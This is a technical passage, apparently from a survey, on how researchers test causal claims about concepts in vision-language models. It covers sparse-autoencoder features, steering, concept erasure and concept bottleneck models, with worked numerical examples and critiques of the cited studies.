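A vector can also describe how further training, or fine-tuning, changes a model. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues, in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, fine-tuned LLaVA to emphasise places, colours or sentiments. They ran the same images through the original and fine-tuned models and grouped the original activations into 20 clusters for each word studied, such as "bus". They treated the centre uₖ of each cluster as a concept. If aₘ and bₘ are the original and fine-tuned activations for image m, the shift vector for cluster k is

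Δₖ = average of (bₘ − aₘ) over the images in cluster k

The researchers added Δₖ to uₖ and compared the words associated with the result to those for the closest matching cluster in the fine-tuned model. The overlap was usually higher than without Δₖ, though far from complete. They conclude that the original model's concepts can be moved towards the fine-tuned ones without more training.

Some of this agreement follows from the arithmetic. The centre uₖ is the average of the original activations in the cluster, so uₖ + Δₖ is the average of the fine-tuned activations for the same images. A close match shows that those images still form a group after fine-tuning, but not that adding Δₖ would make the original model behave like the fine-tuned one.

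To test effects on behaviour, Khayatan and colleagues used other vectors, which they computed from the difference between groups of answers and added at LLaVA's last layer. A vector from "yes" to "no" changed 828 answers to "no" and lowered accuracy on yes/no questions from 90.8% to 69.0%. Accuracy on other questions fell by about two points. A vector from "white" to "black" added 441 "black" answers but removed only 98 "white" ones, so most of the new "black" answers must have replaced answers other than "white". A vector added at the last layer acts almost directly on the scores of the output words, so it can make a model say "black" without changing how the model represents the colour of anything in the picture.

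## Sparse autoencoder features as candidate causes

A researcher has to choose a concept before computing its vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions, called features, from a model's activations without any labels, and people or other models name them afterwards. It can therefore find concepts that nobody thought to test. But the names are guesses, and even a correctly named feature may have no effect on the model's answers.

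### How a sparse autoencoder works

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on the activations of CLIP's image encoder. An SAE has an encoder and a decoder of its own. The encoder turns an activation vector v into a longer vector a of feature activations, and the decoder uses a to rebuild v:

a = ReLU(W_encᵀ(v − b))

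v̂ = W_decᵀ a + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The activation aₖ shows how strongly feature k fires, and the feature's decoder direction wₖ is what it contributes to the reconstruction. Training minimises the loss

L = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σₖ aₖ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises active features, so the SAE has to rebuild each vector from few features. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the K strongest features. The largest SAEs in the study had 64 features for every number in the original vector, or 65,536 features for a vector of 1,024 numbers.

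To intervene on feature k, a researcher replaces aₖ with a chosen value α, decodes, and lets the model continue with the result. Setting α to zero removes the feature, and a large α raises it. However, this changes v in two ways:

v′ − v = (α − aₖ)wₖ + (v̂ − v)

The second part is the SAE's reconstruction error, which enters the model even if α equals aₖ. For SAEs at CLIP's last layer, Pach and colleagues report that reconstructions captured 31.3% of the variance with K = 1, 66.8% with K = 20 and 74.9% with K = 50. Suppose P(yes) for the restaurant question is 0.60 with the original activations, 0.54 with the reconstruction, and 0.51 when the "wine glass" feature is also set to zero. The feature's effect is then 0.03. Comparing with the original activations would give 0.09, because the difference would include the reconstruction error.

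*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by keeping the original vector and adding only (α − aₖ)wₖ. This preserves everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. If some of the information about the glass is in that remainder, setting the feature to zero will underestimate the effect of the glass.

### From a feature to a causal claim

Suppose a feature fires most strongly on photographs of laid tables with wine glasses. A researcher names it "wine glass", sets it to zero, and finds that P(yes) falls. The photographs may also share tablecloths, so the name has to be tested on other images before the drop can be attributed to glasses. The feature's effect also has to match its name. If raising the feature makes the model describe candles, "wine glass" is at best part of the right name. If a feature responds to both glasses and chandeliers, setting it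 to zero removes some of the influence of both. Even a correctly named feature may carry only a small part of a real glass's effect, because other features can also represent glasses.

### Single-concept features in CLIP

Pach and colleagues measure how far a feature responds to a single concept by comparing the images that activate it. Let rₙₘ be the product of the feature's activations for images n and m, each rescaled to between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ the cosine similarity of the two images according to another encoder, DINOv2. The monosemanticity score is a weighted average:

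MS = Σ rₙₘ sₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ

(The paper's formula divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. That would give every rarely active feature a score near zero, whereas the reported scores reach 1.00.)

The best original neuron at each layer scored 0.01, while the best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. SAEs with no more features than the layer had neurons also reached 0.57 to 0.86, so the improvement does not come only from having more features. In 1,000 comparisons, people looked at the top 16 images for each of two neurons or features and chose the set that seemed more focused on one thing. Their choices matched the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

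The score compares whole images, so it doesn't identify which part of an image activates the feature. If the photographs of glasses all show similar restaurant tables, a "glass" feature and a "tablecloth" feature will both score highly. A feature that activates on only two nearly identical photographs would also score close to 1.

Pach and colleagues then inserted an SAE between the image encoder and the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They gave LLaVA a white image, asked for a short love poem, and raised the value α of a feature whose top images showed pencils. As α increased, the poem took on attributes of pencils and eventually mentioned nothing else. They also lowered a "knife" feature for a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board. LLaVA first called the knives wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still described the board and the strawberries. This second test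 used negative values of α, which a ReLU encoder never produces. Negative values go beyond removing the feature and push the activation in the opposite direction.

In a larger test, the researchers set one feature at a time to 100 while LLaVA described an image in one word. They then measured the CLIP similarity between that word and the 16 images that most strongly activated the feature.

| Input | Without steering | With steering |
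|---|---|---|
| White image, 1,000 features | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 10 features | 0.211 | 0.263 |

Random pairs of an image and a class name average 0.185, and correct pairs average 0.283, so steering moved the answers towards the images that activate the feature by about half the difference. The comparison doesn't use a name for the feature, so a naming error can't affect it. However, the word may match something else in those images, and the study does not compare the result with steering in a random direction at the same strength.

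### Names from examples

Researchers usually name a feature by showing a VLM the images that activate it most strongly and asking what they have in common. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such names predict the feature's behaviour. Given only the name, a VLM judged whether it applied to each of up to 200 new images, half of which activated the feature. The researchers scored the judgements with F1, which combines precision and recall and is about 50% for random guesses.

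The most strongly activating images were often a poor basis for naming a feature. For images of stained tissue, names based on them scored 63.6%, compared with 69.9% for names based on a random selection from the top 60% of activating images. For satellite images, names based on the most strongly activating images scored 65.0%, compared with 71.2% for the best selection. Meissen and colleagues suggest that the most strongly activating images are often outliers. For example, a feature for weakly stained tissue may activate most strongly on empty slides, which have no tissue to stain.

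Contrasting images also help the VLM name the feature. Meissen and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs meant to differ only in the feature's concept. For synthetic faces, GPT-4.1 reached 67.2% with these pairs and 65.9% with ordinary images in which the feature was inactive, while Qwen3-VL did slightly worse with the pairs (64.7% versus 66.9%). GPT-4.1 also did slightly worse with the pairs on tissue and satellite images. A generator can remove glasses from a face, but it is unclear what should replace the water in a satellite image of open water.

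As a check, they applied the test to directions trained to detect labelled facial attributes. The correct labels scored 88.2% and the automatic names scored 85.2% to 87.5%. The method can therefore find the right name when a direction has a clear meaning, and the lower scores for SAE features may partly reflect features that no short phrase describes well. A high score does not rule out confounding, because "restaurant table" may predict very well when a "wine glass" feature fires.

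### Names from an intervention

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues name a feature by its effect on the VLM's output. They give the VLM a white image, add the feature's vector wₖ, scaled by α, to the image encoder's activations at every position, and ask the VLM to describe the highlighted element. This requires no example images. They also tried a hybrid method that raises the feature while showing the VLM the five images that activate it most strongly.

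The table compares these methods with naming the feature from the five images alone. IoU measures how much the area where the feature fires overlaps with the area that segmentation software marks for the name. AUROC is the probability that a picture generated from the name activates the feature more than a random photograph does. Synthetic activation is the feature's average activation on the generated pictures. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is the result with inactive regions masked in the example images, and the second is the result with active regions highlighted.

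| Model and measure | White image | Examples | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, IoU | 0.211 | 0.211 / 0.198 | 0.216 / 0.203 |
| Gemma 3, AUROC | 0.675 | 0.723 / 0.791 | 0.788 / 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, synthetic activation | 0.324 | 0.330 / 0.364 | 0.461 / 0.505 |
| InternVL3, IoU | 0.220 | 0.224 / 0.201 | 0.228 / 0.203 |
| InternVL3, AUROC | 0.655 | 0.768 / 0.775 | 0.823 / 0.833 |
| InternVL3, synthetic activation | 0.141 | 0.187 / 0.183 | 0.254 / 0.252 |

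The white-image method did about as well as the example-based method on IoU but worse on AUROC, and the hybrid did best on both. A fourth measure, the CLIP similarity between the name and the example images, hardly differed between methods.

Unlike the example-based scores, the white-image result is evidence that, for at least some features, what activates the feature matches its effect on the output. The names come only from that effect, yet they predict better than chance which images activate the feature. Random directions of the same length served as a control and had an AUROC of 0.44 on a sample of 1,000 features, compared with 0.69 for the real features. The control also matters because the largest Gemma 3 model described a bird in flight when it received the white image without any intervention, so a researcher who raised a feature and got "bird" could easily have mistaken that answer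 for the feature's meaning.

Ferrando and colleagues argue that naming features by intervention avoids mistakes caused by context. For one feature, the example images led to the name "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the intervention led to a description of dense, thin branches with berries. For more than 40% of the 300 features with the largest difference in IoU between the two methods, highlighted examples produced the name of an animal where the intervention produced a background. This fell to less than 8% when the inactive regions were masked. The percentages don't apply to features in general, because the methods disagreed most on these 300, but they suggest that masking prevents most of these errors without an intervention.

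The AUROC test can miss the same kind of mistake. A generated picture of a bird on a branch also shows a branch, so it can activate a "branch" feature even though the name is wrong.

### Two features in the same place

Masking doesn't help distinguish two features that fire on the same pixels, such as one that responds to the presence of a pattern and one that responds to its density. To separate such features, Gu and colleagues change a feature in the patches where it is most active, pass the result through the rest of the image encoder, and reconstruct the image with a trained decoder. The top examples for one feature could have indicated pale tail feathers, the tail's position or a bird in flight. Raising the feature made the tail whiter in the reconstructed image, which favours the first explanation.

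To measure whether these pictures help, they asked a language model that accepts images, GPT-5.6-Terra, which of two similar new photographs would activate a feature more. For DINOv3 features on photographs of North American birds, the accuracy was:

| Evidence given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A verbal description | 62.8% |
| Images with high activation | 66.3% |
| Images with high and low activation | 73.0% |
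| Images with high and low activation, and reconstructions | 74.8% |

The reconstructions raised accuracy on the last step by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of eight combinations of dataset and encoder, and lowered it by 0.7 points in the eighth. Showing images with low activation, which requires no intervention, helped much more.

The pictures are also not fully reliable. When Gu and colleagues fed the reconstructed images back into the encoder, individual patch features had changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Features of the token that summarises the whole image, which they changed through groups of patch features, did so 87.0% of the time. A picture may therefore reflect the decoder's tendencies as well as the feature's meaning. The study uses image encoders alone, so it tests what a feature represents but not whether a VLM uses it to answer questions.

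### One concept, several features

An SAE may represent one concept with several features. For a wine glass, it might have separate features for the stem, the red liquid and the shiny rim. If any one of these is enough for the model to recognise the glass, setting one feature to zero might lower P(yes) by 0.01, while setting all three to zero might lower it by 0.09. A researcher who tested features one at a time would conclude that the glass hardly affects the answer.

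*VisualScratchpad* addresses this problem by grouping features. For each word in a VLM's answer, it weights the features of every image patch by how much the word attends to that patch, and keeps the 20 highest-scoring features. It then groups features with similar scores across words, so a user can set a whole group to zero. Attention only helps to select the candidates, and setting them to zero tests whether they affect the answer.

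The paper describes three cases with LLaVA-Next-8B. In the first, the model answered that a cup was on a surface when it was on a gloved hand, although features for gloves were active. It answered correctly when the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten". This test changed the prompt rather than directly changing the features, and the new wording may have made "hand" a more likely answer regardless of the image. Asking the reworded question about a cup on a table would help rule that out.

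The second case is closer to a causal test. The model's output described an elderly person with a walking frame as sitting, and features for wheelchairs and sitting were active. Setting those features to zero changed the output to "standing". In the third case, the researchers suppressed "duck" features and raised "rabbit" features for a drawing that can be seen as either animal, and the output then described a rabbit. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show whether either change alone would have been enough.

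A changed answer to one question is weak evidence that the selected features have the right names. If the model was almost undecided between "sitting" and "standing", setting an unrelated group of features to zero might also have changed its answer. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer et al., 2026) shows that people can correct an answer without understanding the error. Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers tried to fix two kinds of mistake in CLIP, one caused by writing in the image and the other by a person's gender. They could scale each feature's activation from zero to twice its original value. All eight corrected both kinds of mistake, including some who had not identified the problem or the feature responsible.

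### How many features are steerable

Labarta and colleagues also cite a finding that about 10–15% of SAE features in CLIP are meaningfully steerable. The figure comes from *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), by Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, where it has a narrow definition. The researchers set one feature to 150 in every patch of an image, because higher values produced no further change. They then compared CLIP's probabilities for a vocabulary of 5,000 words before (P) and after (P′) the intervention:

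S = average over images of Σ_w (P′(w) − P(w))²

A feature counts as steerable if S is above 0.10. If the intervention moves all the probability evenly onto n words that previously had almost none, S is 1/n, so the feature passes if n is less than ten. Raising one word's probability by about 0.32 is also enough. Of 12,000 features sampled from layer 11, 1,322 (11%) were steerable, and about 100 of those moved all the probability to a single word. The 10–15% range applies to the encoder's deeper layers.

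The definition doesn't mention the feature's name, and Joseph and colleagues point out that a feature could meet it by making two unrelated words, such as "carrot" and "organization", equally likely. The figure also covers ordinary neurons, which are steerable in similar proportions. SAEs have an advantage because they have far more features than there are neurons. In samples of a quarter of each, the neurons gave access to about 50 vocabulary words and the features to about 550.

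Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, use other definitions and get much higher shares. They score a feature as interpretable if its activations match those expected from its automatic name, and as steerable if raising its activation moves the output towards the named concept. For an SAE in LLaVA with a CLIP encoder, they tried two steerability thresholds: the average score of all SAE features (0.232) and the average score of CLIP's own neurons (0.173).

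| SAE features | Threshold 0.232 | Threshold 0.173 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable and steerable | 18.8% | 29.1% |
| Steerable only | 25.0% | 43.4% |
| Interpretable only | 19.9% | 9.6% |
| Neither | 36.3% | 17.9% |

Depending on which of these thresholds is used, 44% or 73% of the features are steerable, so a share of steerable features means little without the measure, the threshold and the model. At either threshold, more than half of the steerable features have a low interpretability score. Researchers can change the output with these features but can't say with much confidence which concept they have changed.

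Kulkarni and colleagues respond by discarding features that score poorly and adding units trained to predict concepts chosen in advance, as in a concept bottleneck model. The combined network has 32,169 features instead of 65,536. Its average interpretability rose from 0.154 to 0.244 and its steerability on a white image from 0.203 to 0.250, while CLIP's ImageNet accuracy with the reconstructed activations fell only from 74.1% to 73.8%. Some of the gain in interpretability comes from the training itself, because the new units are trained to match CLIP's predictions and a CLIP model also scores them. The improvement was similar when six other models did the scoring, but these were all CLIP-type models and may make similar errors.

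Two further results limit what named features can explain. Setting a feature to zero damaged the reconstruction about four times as much, on average, when the feature was neither interpretable nor steerable as when it was both. Features without a reliable name therefore carry much of what the encoder passes on. Across 1,329 concepts, the correlation between a concept's steerability in LLaVA and in UnCLIP, a model that generates images, was only 0.06. The two models use different versions and layers of CLIP, which may explain some of the disagreement, but a concept's strong effect in one system does not reliably predict its effect in another.

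### From an empty image to an ordinary photograph

As with a concept vector, raising a feature on a white image shows only that the feature can bring a concept into the output. In ordinary photographs, the feature may never reach the value used in the intervention. In Pach and colleagues' experiment, the image encoder divides a picture into 24 × 24 = 576 patches, and the intervention sets the feature to 100 in each. Suppose a real wine glass covers 12 patches and activates its feature at 5 in each. The total activation is then 60 in the photograph and 57,600 under the intervention, 960 times as much.

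A white image also contains nothing else that could influence the answer. Raising a "wine glass" feature in a white image might increase P(yes) from 0.05 to 0.90, but setting it to zero in a photograph of a restaurant might lower P(yes) only from 0.95 to 0.94, because the tablecloths and the menu already support the answer. Conversely, a feature that has no effect in a white image might have one in a photograph. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some features without a visible effect may work only together with others, and a white image doesn't activate those others.

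Counterfactual pairs give a more direct test, as they do for concept vectors. The researcher runs the model on the photograph with the glass, but replaces the feature's value in each patch with its value from the edited photograph without the glass. This is better than setting the feature to zero, which would also remove activation caused by other objects, such as a glass vase. Repeating the test with larger groups of features shows how much of the glass's effect on the output the SAE captures.

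Joseph and colleagues' experiments with writing in images come close to this test. They added a misleading word to ordinary photographs and selected the features that fired more strongly with the word than without it, along with features whose directions were similar to theirs. They set these 495 features, about 1% of the total, to zero. CLIP's accuracy on three sets of photographs with misleading words rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.7 points. Written words therefore affect CLIP's answers partly through these features as a group.

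The same approach worked less well for backgrounds. The Waterbirds dataset shows water birds and land birds against water or land backgrounds, and CLIP classified only 22.4% of the worst-affected group correctly. Setting background features to zero at one layer raised this to at most 24.6%, or to 36.6% when the researchers accepted some loss of accuracy in the other groups. The background may affect the answer through features they did not select or through the part of the activations that the SAE did not reconstruct.

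## Erasing concepts and building models around them

Setting selected features to zero leaves in place any information that other features carry about the same concept. Concept erasure instead changes an embedding until a method, usually a linear one, can no longer read the concept from it. A more radical option is to build a model that computes its answer from named concepts, so that each concept can be changed by changing a single number.

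### What a projection removes

The simplest erasure method uses a unit vector v that represents the concept:

x′ = x − (x·v)v

The new embedding scores zero for the concept because x′·v = 0. Steering usually adds the same vector to every input, whereas a projection subtracts a different amount from each.

Two concepts with similar vectors can't be separated this way. In two dimensions, let the vector for "wine glass" be v = (1, 0) and the vector for "tablecloth" be u = (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with the embedding x = (2, 1.5) has a glass score of 2 and a tablecloth score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.4. Erasing the glass gives x′ = (0, 1.5), which also lowers the tablecloth score to 1.2. If the model responds only to tablecloths, its output will still change, and the glass will seem to have caused the change.

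For a CLIP-type model, one can work out the effect of a projection without running the model again. If t is a caption's embedding, then

x′·t = x·t − (x·v)(v·t)

Erasing a concept lowers the image's score with a caption by the image's match with the concept times the concept's match with the caption. Neither match requires the concept to be in the photograph. A photograph of an empty restaurant table might match "wine glass" at 0.3 because restaurants and wine glasses have similar embeddings. If "wine glass" matches the restaurant caption at 0.2 and the caption for a home dining room at 0.1, erasing it reduces the restaurant caption's lead by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. At CLIP's maximum scaling, that could turn odds of about 95 to 5 into even odds, although the photograph contains no wine glass.

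### Protecting the other concepts

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, propose a projection called Ortho that fixes the scores of all the listed concepts at once. The columns of the matrix C are the concept vectors, G is CᵀC, and s lists the desired scores, which are zero for erased concepts and unchanged for the rest. The closest embedding with those scores is

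r = x − CG⁺(Cᵀx − s)

where G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, which also works if some concept vectors are redundant. In the two-dimensional example, r is (0, 3), with a glass score of zero and a tablecloth score of 2.4. The embedding has moved by 2.5 instead of 2. If the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.95 instead of 0.6, it would have to move by 6.4, perhaps to a point that no real photograph produces. Ortho also protects only the concepts on the list.

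A researcher can also train a model to forget a concept. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) do this for text in *CausaLM*, using the language model BERT. In their main example, a classifier judges the sentiment of news articles, and the question is whether it responds to adjectives or to the politicians whom the articles discuss. They train a second copy of BERT with an adversarial task, which penalises the copy if its representation still reveals the "treated" concept, here adjectives. Another task makes it retain the "control" concept, the politician. They then compare the average probability of each class l under the original representation φ and the altered one φ′:

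TReATE = Σₗ | E[zₗ(φ(X))] − E[zₗ(φ′(X))] |

If the average probabilities change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.6. Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect. Any other change the extra training makes to the representation also counts towards the effect.

Feder and colleagues report that repeated projection without control concepts tends to overestimate effects. But choosing controls requires a causal assumption. If a politician's name influences which adjectives a journalist uses, holding the adjectives fixed while erasing the politician excludes the indirect part of the politician's total effect.

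In *Seeing Through VisualBERT*, Bandyopadhyay, Hasanuzzaman and Ekbal (2024) study offensive memes with VisualBERT, a model that processes images and text together. They train it on each meme along with a weighted sum of 18 concept vectors, such as "racism", "nazism" and "holocaust". They remove a concept by setting its weight to zero, then record the absolute change in the predicted probability.

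The remaining concepts could still reveal the treated concept after it is removed, since "nazism" partly implies "holocaust". The researchers therefore estimate a linear map that reconstructs each concept from the others, and project the concept vectors so that this map returns zero. This takes from the other concepts whatever would reveal the treated one, whereas CausaLM tries to keep its control concepts intact.

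With the projection, the 18 concepts had similar average effects. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues interpret this as a lack of bias, but the projection may be hiding real differences. They also compared each meme's five most influential concepts with those that people had marked as relevant. The top five included 26% of the relevant concepts with the projection and 30% without it, while the top five from six methods based on gradients or similar attributions included 27% to 31%. Five concepts drawn at random from the 18 would include 28% on average. The estimated effects could still be correct, because a model can rely on irrelevant concepts, but this comparison doesn't support them.

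VisualBERT also still receives the meme's original words and picture during the intervention, so Holocaust content in the meme can influence the output even when the weight for "holocaust" is zero. The intervention measures only the effect that passes through the added vector, in a model trained to use that vector.

### Sets of concepts that suffice or that matter together

Erasing one concept at a time gives misleading results if several concepts can each support the same answer, so Canizales and colleagues search for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the model's answer when every other listed concept is erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the answer while the other listed concepts remain.

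| When the model answers "restaurant" | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Tablecloth or menu is enough | {tablecloth}; {menu} | {tablecloth, menu} |
| Tablecloth and menu are both needed | {tablecloth, menu} | {tablecloth}; {menu} |

Every abductive set shares at least one concept with every contrastive set. One of the study's search algorithms uses this relationship to find both kinds together. Another tries all sets of one or two concepts. The last tests every set found for one image on the other images.

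A vocabulary of 300 concepts has 2³⁰⁰ subsets, too many to check one by one, so the searches rely on monotonicity, the assumption that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original answer. Under this assumption, a set is sufficient if the model keeps its answer when every other concept is erased, which takes one run to check. When Canizales and colleagues restored random concepts to sets that had passed this check, the model kept its answer in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the images. CLIP kept its correct answers on deer in 88% of cases. Many "sufficient" sets are therefore sufficient only while certain other concepts stay erased. The definition of a contrastive explanation doesn't require monotonicity, but a search that shrinks a set by dropping one concept at a time may miss a smaller set if the assumption fails.

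The researchers compared Ortho with two existing erasure methods:

- SpLiCE rebuilds the embedding as a sparse sum of concept vectors and leaves out the erased ones. For the image classifier VGG19, rebuilding alone often changed the answer, so the researchers did not use SpLiCE with that model.
- LEACE learns from examples labelled for the concept, and makes the smallest change after which no linear classifier can detect it. It was slow, and found no sufficient sets within the search limits in the four main experiments.

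They tested zero-shot CLIP and four ordinary classifiers, two based on ResNet18 and two on VGG19. The images came from RIVAL10, which has ten classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT, which has ten classes of satellite images. Each concept vector was the average of CLIP's text embeddings for many captions, such as "a photo of a {concept}". For the ordinary classifiers, one linear map took each embedding into CLIP's space, where the concept was erased, and another took it back.

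Erasing "harbour" alone was enough to change the answer for some correctly classified ships. For others, erasing "bay" and "countryside" together changed it. These other images had a negative score for "countryside", and setting a negative score to zero makes an image more like the countryside, so "erasing" the concept partly adds it.

In each of the four main experiments, at least one erasure method needed no more than five explanations to cover all the images. Sets of one or two concepts usually applied to more images than larger sets. The most common explanations tended to recur when the researchers split the images into two halves, which is evidence that the explanations describe the model's behaviour on a group of images. The broad coverage is less surprising, because one algorithm looks for sets that many images share and has many to choose from. It found more than 10,000 sufficient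 sets per image on average for satellite images of lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture.

CLIP is the only VLM among the five models, and some of its explanations are hard to believe. The most widely applicable ones included "fairy" and "coal" for satellite images of annual crops, and "smoke", "rat" and "duck" together for water that CLIP mistook for forest. CLIP may associate these words with the images, but the vectors may also represent something that the words don't describe. CLIP's embeddings have 512 dimensions here and its vocabulary has 150 concepts, so erasing all of the concepts leaves at least 362 dimensions untouched, and a "sufficient" concept is sufficient only together with those unnamed dimensions.

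### Testing dependence by betting

The searches for sufficient sets give no error rate for the concepts they report. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*, provide one by testing the null hypothesis that the model's output doesn't depend on a concept's score once the other scores are known.

The test works like a gambler with a starting capital of 1. For each new observation, the gambler bets that the real concept score can be told apart from a substitute score, drawn to fit the other concepts. If vₜ is the share of capital staked and κₜ the payoff, between −1 and 1, the capital becomes

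Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁(1 + vₜκₜ)

If the null hypothesis is true, real and substitute scores are interchangeable and the bets are fair, so the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A researcher can stop as soon as the capital reaches 20 and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, without fixing the number of images in advance. A gambler who stakes 20% of the capital each time and always wins in full reaches 20 after 17 bets. Concepts whose tests stop sooner rank as more important. Teneggi and Sulam apply this test to whole collections and to single images, with several VLMs, and also control the share of false discoveries across concepts.

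This error control covers claims of dependence, which are weaker than claims about the effect of an intervention. As with adjustment, an unlisted confounder can mislead. If the model responds to tablecloths and not to glasses, but the list omits tablecloths, the test may correctly find a dependence on the glass score even though removing the glass would change nothing. If the list contains both "wine glass" and "stemware", each score may add almost nothing once the other is known, so the test could miss both even if glasses have a large effect. The guarantee also requires a good model of how the scores vary together, because poor substitute scores would make the bets unfair.

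### Decomposing an embedding into words

Some methods describe an embedding in terms of concepts before anyone intervenes. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) introduced one such method, GRACE, in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*. GRACE first computes the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and the vectors for thousands of words. A small network suppresses most of these similarities, and the rest become weights that sum to 1. Rotating the weighted sum of the word vectors gives a rebuilt embedding. Text vectors can't reproduce image embeddings exactly, so GRACE learns to preserve the similarities between images.

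On a benchmark of video pairs, the weights predicted people's similarity ratings better than any other method tested, with an average rank correlation of 0.56. The weights therefore capture much of what people notice, but less of what the VLM uses. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 61.9% with its original embeddings to 48.0% with the rebuilt ones, and its answer stayed the same only about 60% of the time.

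The weights can suggest biases to test. For example, "Tokyo" was the strongest concept for rickshaws, and the watch-related term "casio g" was among the strongest for several devices with displays. These weights don't show that CLIP needs either concept to recognise the object. During training on ImageNet, GRACE also used the class labels to make the weights similar within each class, so a concept may dominate a class partly because of that training.

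Peirone and colleagues tried an intervention in which they set one concept's weight to zero, rescaled the others, and recomputed the similarity of two videos. The similarity score hardly changed with GRACE and fell more with SpLiCE, which they present as an advantage of GRACE. But the test changes the decomposition, not the VLM, and rescaling strengthens the remaining concepts. For example, if the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, removing the first raises the others to 0.5 each. The researchers say they do not establish a strict causal relation between the decomposition and the model's behaviour on other tasks.

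### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

In a concept bottleneck model, the output really does depend on the concept scores, because nothing else reaches it. The part that computes the answer from the scores is often linear. Some versions learn the scores from human labels, while others project the embeddings of an existing model onto concept vectors. A simple bottleneck for the restaurant question might be

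log-odds of "yes" = −1.0 + 0.5 × glass + 1.5 × tablecloth

With both scores at 1, P(yes) is 0.73. Setting the glass score to 0 gives 0.62, so the effect is 0.11. This figure is exact, with no sampling error, and doesn't require an edited photograph.

This is the exact effect of changing the glass score, which may differ from the effect of removing the glass itself. If someone edits the glass out of the photograph, the network that predicts the scores might lower the glass score only to 0.1 and also lower the tablecloth score to 0.8. P(yes) would then be 0.56, and the effect of the edit would be 0.17.

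Leakage widens this gap, because a score's exact value can carry information about something other than its concept. Suppose the glass score is 0.9 for a glass in a restaurant and 0.8 for the same glass at home. If the output layer gives the score a weight of 10, the location alone shifts the log-odds by 1. Changing the restaurant score to 0 then lowers the log-odds by 9. A user would attribute the whole drop to the glass, although the weight may be so large mainly because it helps to detect the location.

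One check is to round every score to 0 or 1 before computing the answer. A fall in accuracy suggests that the exact scores carried extra information, but rounding also discards real uncertainty, for example about a blurred glass.

### Concepts that influence each other

A standard bottleneck predicts all its concepts in parallel, so changing one score doesn't change the others, which for some concepts gives an implausible scene. A model that judges whether the weather is bad might add 1.0 to the log-odds of bad weather for rain and 0.8 for open umbrellas. Setting "rain" to absent lowers the log-odds by 1.0, but the people in the picture still hold up their umbrellas. If three quarters of them would close their umbrellas without rain, the average fall would be 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.6. The bottleneck gives the direct effect of rain, so a user who treats it as the total effect will underestimate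 the total.

Two newer designs place the concepts in a causal graph and compute each one from its causes, so intervening on a concept also updates whatever depends on it. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (2025) reports that such models generalise as well as opaque ones, and that when a person corrects a wrongly predicted concept, the predictions that depend on it also improve. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) derives the graph from data and from background knowledge such as scientific literature. Its models responded better to interventions than standard bottlenecks did, without losing accuracy.

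The background knowledge matters because data alone often can't determine the direction of a causal arrow. If rain and umbrellas occur together, "rain causes umbrellas" and "umbrellas cause rain" can fit the photographs equally well. A model with the wrong arrow would predict that closing the umbrellas stops the rain. It would still compute that effect exactly, and it might be just as accurate on ordinary photographs.

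### When a bottleneck imitates a VLM

Researchers can train a bottleneck to reproduce an existing VLM's answers and estimate concept effects from the imitation, but the two models can respond differently to an intervention even if they agree on every available photograph. Suppose wine glasses and white tablecloths always appear together in the training photographs. The VLM outputs "restaurant" when it detects a tablecloth, while the imitation relies only on the glass. Their answers match on all of these photographs, but removing the glass from a photograph changes the imitation's answer and not the VLM's.

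More photographs of the same kind can't reveal the difference, because the two concepts always occur together in them. Real collections contain some exceptions, but these may be too few to affect training. An imitation also learns only the concepts in its vocabulary. If the VLM relies on dim light and the vocabulary doesn't include it, the imitation attributes that influence to whichever listed concepts usually accompany dim light.

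Comparing how the two models' answers change across counterfactual pairs can expose the mismatch. Training the imitation on these pairs as well as on ordinary photographs would push the weight toward the tablecloth.

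## Checking estimates against known effects

Researchers can rarely check an estimated effect directly, because they can only approximate the comparison that defines the true effect, such as the same photograph with only one object changed. A wrong estimate can also sound reasonable, such as the claim that a model calls a room a restaurant because of its tablecloths when the model doesn't use tablecloths at all. Even when two methods agree, both may be wrong because they pick up the same correlation. Researchers therefore test methods on cases where they know the effect or can measure it well.

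### Sources of a known answer

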